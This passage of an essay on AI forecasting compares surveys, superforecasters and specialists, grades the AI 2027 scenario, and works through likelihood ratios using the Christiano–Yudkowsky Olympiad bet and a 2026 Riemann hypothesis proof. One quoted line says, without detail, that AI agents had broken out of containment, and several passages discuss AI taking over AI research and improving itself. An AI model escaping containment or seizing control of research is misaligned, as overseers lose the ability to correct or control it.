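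The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If they do, even optimistic researchers expected AI progress in mathematics to come nearly three decades later than it did.

### Superforecasters and specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a closer comparison, because superforecasters and specialists worked from the same list of questions in the same four months. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

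| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters', but both groups gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance. If each probability counts as a single forecast, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

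The participants had some warning about MATH. Google's Minerva solved more than half of the problems in the summer of 2022, and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Minerva's result also made Barnett doubt his own bet.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The questions that weren't about AI covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. On climate technology, the specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists also expected a lower price for hydrogen made with renewable electricity,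 and their forecast was further from the actual price. People who work on a technology may expect more from it than outsiders do, which would have made the specialists more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture even if neither group had better judgement.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor specialists beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. The institute thinks the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

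The institute also found no link between how well participants did on the 38 short-run questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

### Predictions for 2025

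The 421 people who forecast 2025 for a website called AI Digest were unlike either group. Most had some experience in AI but not much, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
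|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
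| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the one for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in some respondents' written explanations. Some had judged the test hard without extrapolating from the recent trend in scores, and others had expected AI companies not to publicize high scores because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

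The respondents also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to mean much.

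People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark results than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Cotra came third out of the 421. According to her own review on Planned Obsolescence, she overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after her forecast, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. She also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the true figure. Since she still finished third, her errors must have been small compared with other people's.

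Cotra noted that her mistakes contradicted the usual view that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness. At first she thought she had misread the revenue question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. The companies' total revenue for the year was close to $17 billion. Then she realized that she had probably just multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by a growth rate. A friend told her the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI reached the same number. Applying her growth rate to that number gives about $24 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of her error.

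She predicted $110 billion for December 2026, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July, so this forecast will probably be too low as well.

### Ranges that were too narrow

All these comparisons use a single best guess or a probability. A forecaster can also give ranges, which can be tested by checking whether results fall inside them as often as the forecaster predicted. Carlini (2025) could tell that many of his readers were overconfident before he could grade any answers, because their 90% ranges contradicted one another.

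If half of a group is 90% sure that a number will be between 10 and 20, and the other half is 90% sure it will be between 30 and 40, at least half the group will be wrong. Carlini saw this pattern on the programming-contest question and found similarly narrow ranges throughout. Some respondents were 90% sure, about two years ahead, that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

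A few answers to the contest question were probably wrong when people gave them, because their ranges ended below the median human entrant, a level OpenAI's o1 model had probably already passed. Carlini thought these people might have last tried an AI system in early 2023. Like the survey respondents who expected simple Python programs in 2025, they didn't know what AI could already do. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by first spending an hour with the latest models.

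The spread of answers can reveal overconfidence but not who is right. If everyone had given the same narrow range, Carlini would have had nothing to object to until the result came in.

### Progress in 2026

In an October 2026 review of the previous 18 months, Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Much of his evidence comes from the LEAP panel, which he joined as a forecaster in August 2025.

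| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
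| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first row can be compared with the AI Digest survey. Around the start of 2025, the survey's self-selected respondents predicted that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and they were right. Later in 2025, most members of a carefully chosen panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The panel made its forecasts later and still did worse, unless the two questions counted scores differently. The AI Digest respondents may have been following the benchmark more closely, or they may have expected rapid progress in everything and been lucky on this test.

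Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also treated a rise in score from 2% to 4% as a small step. He now thinks it represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, given the curve that such scores tend to follow.

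Only a few people in Todd's comparison, such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, foresaw the results in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That deadline is twelve years later than Todd's. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over about fifteen years is 6% a year, or roughly 13% by the end of 2027. So the experts were about as surprised by the date as Todd was, even though their forecast came true.

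Forecasters who expected slow progress were right about the economy. Most of them predicted no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion at the leading companies by the end of 2026.

Todd's finding about company leaders also depends on how one measures error. He writes that things they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Being a year late is a small error compared with a survey that was wrong by 28 years. But eighteen months is three times as long as promised, which is more than slightly optimistic for a customer who had planned around the promise.

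### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI might take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. It includes many dates and figures so that its authors could check it later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. If a quantity takes twelve months to grow by the amount the scenario predicted for six, the actual pace is 50% of the predicted pace.

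In February 2026 they estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario took about eighteen months. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging over types of prediction gave 58–66%, and averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

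In July they revised their estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

Todd points out that the authors' scenario was the course of events they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median dates. A builder may think eight months is the most likely time for a job and still expect it to take longer, because many things could delay it and few could speed it up. Progress slower than the scenario therefore does not make the authors' forecasts wrong by the same amount.

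The same people then underestimated how fast AI would progress in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had been improving at programming faster than they had expected. They were forecasting when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027.

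In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their own model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They relied on an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so there could easily be no lead over the scenario at all. The lead also concerns only one quantity, which is much harder to check than a benchmark score or a revenue figure.

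### Why these records do not make a ranking

The 2016 survey respondents have a Brier score of 0.21. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reported 0.22 for himself and called it "slightly better than chance". One analysis gave Metaculus users 0.237 on AI questions, although the company replied that it used only a small subset of them. These scores are hard to compare because they come from different questions. A perfect forecaster will average 0.25 on events that each have a 50% chance and 0.09 on events that each have a 10% chance. Brundage may have been a better forecaster than the survey respondents but scored slightly worse because he chose harder questions.

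Even on the same questions, which kind of forecaster looks better can depend on the period. Suppose an optimist gives every milestone an 80% chance and a doubter gives each 40%. The optimist will be closer in a fast year, when AI reaches eight of ten milestones, and the doubter will be closer in a slow year, when it reaches three.

| | Optimist's Brier score | Doubter's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
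| Fast year | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Slow year | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Anyone who compared the forecasters after the fast year would have thought the optimist twice as good. Todd's ranking covers 18 months of fast progress, and it runs from the people who expected the least progress to those who expected the most. The ranking would probably have looked different if he had stopped at the end of 2025 and counted only the benchmarks in Cotra's review.

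Wagers are even harder to compare, because the ones people hear about are not typical. Someone who bets that AI will reach a milestone can win as soon as it does, but someone who bets against it has to wait for the deadline. Suppose that at the start of 2023 people made 100 bets on whether AI would reach various milestones by the end of 2029, and that AI will reach 50 of them, spread evenly over the seven years. By the end of 2026, about 29 people would have won by betting on AI and nobody would have won by betting against it. The famous bets follow this pattern. Barnett and Litt conceded months or years before their deadlines, while Caplan, Kapor and Marcus can still win theirs but have to wait for the deadlines.

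Surveys have the same problem. When Alexander checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones in 2023, any of them could have come early, but only those predicted for before 2023 could have been late.

Some results also give bettors more to write about. Barnett had mistakes to explain, and his explanation is worth reading. A doubter who wins because nothing happened has no event or mistake to explain, so he may not write about the bet at all. If half of all bettors lose, and 40% of losers but only 10% of winners write about it, losers will write four out of five published accounts. A reader who knows only these accounts will think that people who bet about AI are usually wrong.

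People who report on a group can introduce a similar bias. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the project's staff who did well in the AI Digest survey, placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The list includes only those who agreed to share their names. Eli Lifland had good reason to leave himself out, since he had helped decide the results, but readers can't know how any other staff who took part did.

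How accurate forecasters look depends heavily on which predictions are graded. The AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year. Todd looked at the same kind of people and found them only slightly too optimistic. Both findings can be right because loud predictions tend to be extreme, and because a prediction that comes true nine months late counts as a miss in the ledger but as nearly right in Todd's review.

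Schmidt's success deserves the same caution. He made his prediction about mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But thousands of people make public predictions about AI, so someone will have predicted whatever happens. His other forecasts would show whether he understood something the experts had missed.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would require the forecasters to answer the same questions on the same day. Even a week can matter, as Cotra found when o3 was announced. Of the 413 people in the AI Futures Project's ranking, 138 answered before that announcement and 275 after it. Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before it. Those who answered earlier made up a third of the field but held only eight of the top 41 places, so the news probably helped those who answered later.

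The forecasters would also have to agree beforehand to publish all the scores, so that nobody could withdraw after a bad year. They would need to take many questions from different fields and answer them again every year for several years, because a single surge in AI progress can settle dozens of questions the same way.

Levermore would like political commentators, technical experts and professional forecasters to all answer detailed questions, and suggests asking what has happened instead of what is feasible. Questions about what has happened are easier to judge, but they leave out feasible things that nobody has tried.

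A comparison of forecasters should also include a simple rule, such as extending a trend line. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters looked equally skilled, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that a trend line did at least as well as either group.

LEAP already meets several of these conditions because it is a repeated survey that puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. It can't easily include company leaders, who usually choose the subject and date of their own predictions. It also doesn't include people like Ruth, whose knowledge is about family holidays.

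She and Omar could run a small version themselves. Each would write ten questions about what AI will have done by the end of the year, and both would answer all twenty on the same afternoon, without looking at anyone else's forecasts. That way neither could win just by choosing easy questions. They could also include a baseline forecast that nothing will change, which gives every new achievement a probability of zero. On 31 December they would score all three sets of forecasts, count anything that hadn't happened as a "no", and send the results to the friends who had heard them argue. With only twenty questions, luck would still affect the scores a lot, so they would have to do it again the following year.

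## How far one result should change a forecast

Suppose an AI system plans good holidays for two of the three families and Omar wins his $70. He had given this a 45% chance and Ruth had given it 15%, so the result was three times as probable on his view as on hers. That figure, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. If the system had failed, the ratio would have been 0.85 / 0.55, or about 1.5, in Ruth's favour.

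A friend who had trusted them equally on AI, at odds of 1 to 1, should now favour Omar by 3 to 1. A friend who had trusted Ruth four times as much should still slightly prefer her, by 4 to 3. The rule is

**odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

Some forecasters measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds, so that they can add up the bits from separate results. Omar's win counts for 1.6 bits. A result that surprises everyone can still count for zero bits. If Ruth and Omar had both given the system a 5% chance, its success would suggest that both had misjudged AI, but would give no reason to believe one over the other next time.

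### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were looking for something to bet on. Christiano expected AI to transform the world fairly smoothly, with large economic effects well before the most dangerous systems arrived, while Yudkowsky expected something closer to business as usual until a sudden end. Christiano offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology, but they struggled to find a disagreement that would resolve soon, because both predicted the next few years by extending the same trends.

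Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found something to bet on in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high-school students spend two days on six problems worth seven points each. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at about 1% in 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Someone mentioned that Metaculus forecasters were at about 8% for 2025. Yudkowsky thought that was far too low and said "at least 16%". Christiano then read through ten years of Olympiad papers and found that solving four problems had earned a gold medal more often than he remembered. He raised his estimate to 8% for gold and gave 4% for solving the hardest problem.

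*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet with no money at stake. It records both forecasts and, more unusually, how much Christiano would change his mind about other things if he lost.

The wording left room for Yudkowsky and Christiano to mean different things. Both had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest that required developers to release their system openly before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky refused to bet on whether a company would do that. He stood by his 16% probability for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which researchers might show by testing an AI on old problems it had never seen. Christiano meant an AI built before the Olympiad it entered.

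Three years later, OpenAI had new reasoning models. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market about the bet, one trader thought a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems should settle the matter at once. Another replied that a model built after the 2024 Olympiad could not count. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

In a longer comment on the same Manifold market, Christiano explained what "built before" meant. The software and computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen the settings, before the problems came out. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and got no partial credit. A company could not enter a hundred systems and report the one that won. Christiano also estimated how much the ambiguity mattered. If a company could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December, he would have said 10% instead of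 8%, and a gold medal would then have favoured Yudkowsky by 1.6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI announced a gold-medal score that Saturday and Google DeepMind announced one on the Monday. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers. Problem six was the hardest under a rule that Christiano had fixed in advance, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen, but the one he had given 8% did.

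Neither man appears to have published a full account of how the bet ended. Yudkowsky seems to have written in a Manifold reply that he expected them to work it out and hoped they would write it up. A commenter on Christiano's original post reports that the market resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result.

### The arithmetic of the gold medal

With Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, the gold medal favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. The lack of a gold medal would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. That is 0.13 bits, which Christiano rounded to an eighth of a bit.

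The payments are lopsided because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Neither would have been surprised if it hadn't happened, so that result would have been little evidence about whose forecast was better. If they had disagreed in the same way about eight unrelated milestones and none had happened, Christiano would have gained about as much as he lost in July 2025. If one of the eight had happened, his gains and losses would have nearly canceled out.

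This is why Christiano wanted an exact number instead of "at least 16%". If Yudkowsky had said 32%, he would have gained two bits from a gold medal and lost 0.44 bits without one. Yudkowsky didn't change his forecast, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16% after emailing him.

Christiano originally wrote that anyone who gave the two of them equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him if Yudkowsky won. A commenter thought 1.05 times as much was more reasonable, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved the remark to a footnote. The bet compared only a few hours of each man's thinking, so it was limited evidence of whose picture of AI was right. Christiano later said the result also called for caution because Yudkowsky had chosen to challenge the forecast he disagreed with most. Someone who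 looks through twenty of a rival's opinions and challenges the worst one will learn less from winning than the odds suggest.

The same result can also change a belief about AI itself, with a different ratio. Christiano gave figures for two such beliefs. One was that transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, would arrive by 2040. The other was that AI would improve extremely fast once it neared human ability, which is called a "hard takeoff".

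| Belief | Before | If AI won gold | Implied likelihood ratio | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

He published the figures for "before" and "if AI won gold", and the others follow from them. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so the odds doubled. He therefore thought AI was twice as likely to win gold in a world heading for transformative AI by 2040 as in one that was not. Since he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold overall, the chance was 12.8% in the first world and 6.4% in the second.

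The last column follows because a forecaster's possible future opinions, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one:

**0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%**

This gives x = 23.7%. If Christiano had planned to stay at 25% without a gold medal, his average future forecast would have been 26.2%. He should then have forecast 26.2% already, because no one can reasonably expect new evidence to raise their forecast on average.

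A forecaster who raises the estimate after a success but forgets to lower it when nothing happens will end up with an estimate that is too high. The rise to 40% would follow a single day of headlines, whereas the fall of 1.3 points would follow several summers without a success, and most people would never make that second adjustment.

Christiano had also said that if AI won gold in only some of the four years and did not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened, his change of mind would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". So based on the bet alone, his estimate should have been at most 40%. He does not appear to have said how far below that he ended up.

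### Why the medal may have shown little

Three weeks after the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little about how far AI had advanced, because that year's contest happened to have five easy or medium problems and one extremely hard one. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale on which 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that AI solved at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50, a rating he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000.

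AI had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and in 2024 its specialized system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability would have shown up.

Suppose someone wants to know whether AI can now find creative proofs or only work through familiar steps. A creative system might solve the five easier problems 95% of the time and a routine one 80% of the time, so solving them favours creativity by only 1.2 to 1. If a creative system also had a 30% chance of solving the sixth problem and a routine one had none, failing it favours the routine explanation by 1.4 to 1. On these made-up figures, a gold medal won by solving only the five easier problems should make that person slightly less confident that AI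 can find creative proofs.

Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) called medals "a fickle metric" and said that a gold medal from a specialized system might show nothing new. It gave AlphaProof, one such system, a 70% chance of winning gold. It said a gold or silver medal from a general language model would show only that such models were getting better at proofs. It thought a creative solution would be the interesting result, whatever medal the system won.

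One of its forecasts, which fits less well, gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem three or six or produce a creative proof. Language models then solved problem three. Greg Burnham, who had published his expectations before the contest, replied that the problem was unusually easy for its position. More than 15% of the human contestants had solved it, the highest share for a third problem in ten years. He gave this explanation after the result, but it rests on the students' marks, which did not depend on how AI performed. Burnham also said that he had not expected language models to get better at proofs so soon.

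Epoch AI did think the contest showed something about reliability. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they produced five proofs without a logical gap. No software could check those proofs, so the result may matter for other work that only people can judge.

Christiano expected to learn a lot from a gold medal, while Epoch AI learned little from it. Both could be right because they started from different dates. Most of the evidence had arrived before July 2025. Google's systems had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, though with more time than the students got. The median Metaculus date for a gold medal had moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, and to 2026 by July 2024. Shortly before the results, the Manifold market stood at 45%.

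Someone who shared Christiano's original figures and trusted that price should already have put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 at 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7%, or 31%. The medal would then have added nine points instead of fifteen. This assumes that the earlier news mattered only because it made a gold medal more likely. Anyone who went straight from 25% to 40% in July had failed to update on the previous three years of evidence as it arrived.

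A nine-point change is still an update. One reader quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* said that the medal was obviously coming and so was "not an update for anyone paying attention". Another, Garrett Baker, replied that expecting a result eventually is different from expecting it now, from a particular company. He had been fairly confident that Google would be first.

If OpenAI described its method accurately, the method may also have been better evidence about AI outside mathematics than the score was. Christiano had thought the most likely route to gold was a specialized theorem prover in a year with convenient problems. OpenAI said it had instead used a general language model without tools and had done very little work aimed at the Olympiad.

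### Shifting the goalposts

On 15 September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about people who never seem to update. Aaronson (2026) wrote that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both had now happened. He described a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do its latest feat, that no one ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does something else.

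Aaronson says he was among those who were wrong. He calls his present view the sceptical position of 2006, updated for what has happened since. As a test, he imagines sending the news back twenty years, and he is sure he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of an AI "Singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology.

That test catches people who have quietly raised their standards, but it assumes that the person of 2006 understood what the warning signs would mean. A doubter can honestly discover that an old milestone was a poor test. In 1979, for example, Hofstadter would have taken a world-champion chess program as a sign of general intelligence, and he would have been mistaken.

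Suppose a doubter thinks an AI with real mathematical originality would have a 40% chance of proving a certain theorem this year, and an AI without it would have a 2% chance. A proof would then favour originality by 20 to 1. An AI proves the theorem, but it does so by combining known methods on a scale no person could attempt, and the doubter decides that an unoriginal AI had a 20% chance. The ratio drops to 2 to 1. This revision is reasonable if he also raises his forecasts for other things he had ruled out for unoriginal systems, because systems that can prove such a theorem can probably do some of those things too.

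A good way to tell an honest revision from an excuse is to check whether the doubter's other forecasts changed. When Litt conceded his bet, for example, he said he had been wrong about which capabilities the task required. Someone who calls the test worthless but changes none of his other forecasts has probably only found a new reason for the same conclusion.

Past failures also help show how far a result should change a forecast. Under the averaging rule that gave 23.7%, failing a test can lower a forecast only if passing it would raise the forecast. A person who cited AI's failures at Olympiad problems in 2023 as proof of its limits had accepted the Olympiad as a test, and can't dismiss that test because AI later won gold. Epoch AI was consistent, because it had discounted medals before it knew the result.

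It also helps to ask the doubter to name the next task, with a date, a probability and how much success would change their mind. Christiano gave all four in a few paragraphs. Aaronson's shell game works because his imagined opponent always has another task ready but never says how much success at it would change their mind.

Weak evidence can add up. Suppose a doubter gives 5% to some large claim about AI, and five milestones in a row each favour the claim by only 1.2 to 1. If the milestones are independent, he should now be at about 12%. If each had favoured the claim by 3 to 1, he should be at about 93%. He can reasonably argue for a figure between these, but he can stay at 5% only if none of the five favoured the claim at all. His best defence is that the milestones were not independent, since five theorems from one new model may be closer to one result than to five.

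### A milestone named decades in advance

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is harder to discount, because people had named it as a warning sign long before AI could do any serious mathematics. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing machinery to prove the hypothesis. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this remark among the early warnings.

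Almost nobody expected the proof so soon.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A solution in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | About a month before the proof | An AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the LEAP panel | Autumn 2026 | 10% chance of another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year |
| Metaculus | Days before the proof | A solution in 2035 |
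| Claude, the AI model | About the time of the proof | 0.05% chance within 40 days |

On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gave forecasters a strong hint by reporting that human experts had unpacked AI's proof of the weaker result. A month later, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus rarely revisit their answers, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

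A median date such as 2035 doesn't give the chance of a proof in a particular month, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from it. Claude's forecast of 0.05% does make that calculation possible. The proof favors a forecaster who had said 5% over Claude by 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits, which is more evidence than six Olympiad medals would give. Claude had also called any forecast above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its worst mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence. People rarely ask about the chance of a proof within 40 days without a reason, so the question suggested that somebody might already have one.

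People drew very different conclusions from the proof. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the process works. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks AI may be able to start rapidly improving itself within months, because mathematics and AI research require similar abilities. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) concluded more narrowly that AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Williams considered both Yudkowsky's reading and the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case AI could prove the deepest theorems and still struggle to plan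 a wedding.

The proof has a different likelihood ratio for each of these claims. It is very strong evidence that AI is better at mathematics than forecasters believed. For the claim about weddings, the ratio is probably close to 1. For the claim about AI research, it depends on how much of the work has a definite test. An engineer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, so that part seems a lot like mathematics, more so than deciding which experiments deserve a month of computing.

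Some people suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had been easier than everyone thought. Häggström considers this mostly a way of avoiding the conclusion. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts the point but replies that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient AI methods may be too. The suggestion has a little independent support, because the mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been writing his own proof, of more than 900 pages, without AI. He says it still has problems, so it is too early to say that people were about to prove the hypothesis anyway.

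Traders reacted more strongly than the commentators. Within about a week, the price of a bet that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 went from 5% to over 50%. The odds went from 19 to 1 against to better than even, so traders treated the proof as strong enough evidence to multiply the odds by at least 19. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction but added that the old price had been too low. If it had been 20%, multiplying the odds by 4 would have been enough to reach 50%. A large jump may therefore reflect a careless first forecast more than strong evidence.

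### From small milestones to large ones

Cotra faced the same problem in August, when AI was ahead of schedule on her ten tasks for the year. On Planned Obsolescence, she declined to raise her larger forecasts "mechanically", including her 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by December. She argued that the tasks favoured AI and that people she respected had thought her January forecasts too high. Both reasons can be included when calculating how far to change a forecast.

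Suppose her tasks would be running early 75% of the time in a year when AI took over AI research, and 50% of the time in any other year. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.5, which raises her 10% forecast to 14%. The more her choice of tasks favoured AI, the more often the tasks would run early in any year, and the closer the ratio would be to 1. If she also decided that her critics were right and she should have started at 7%, the same ratio would raise that to 10%, so her published forecast would stay the same after both adjustments.

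The date also matters, because only 38% of the year was left by 13 August. If she had spread her 10% evenly over the twelve months, the chance would have fallen to about 4% just because it hadn't happened yet, and the early milestones would then have raised it to about 6%. If she had expected it in December or not at all, the passing months would not have changed her forecast.
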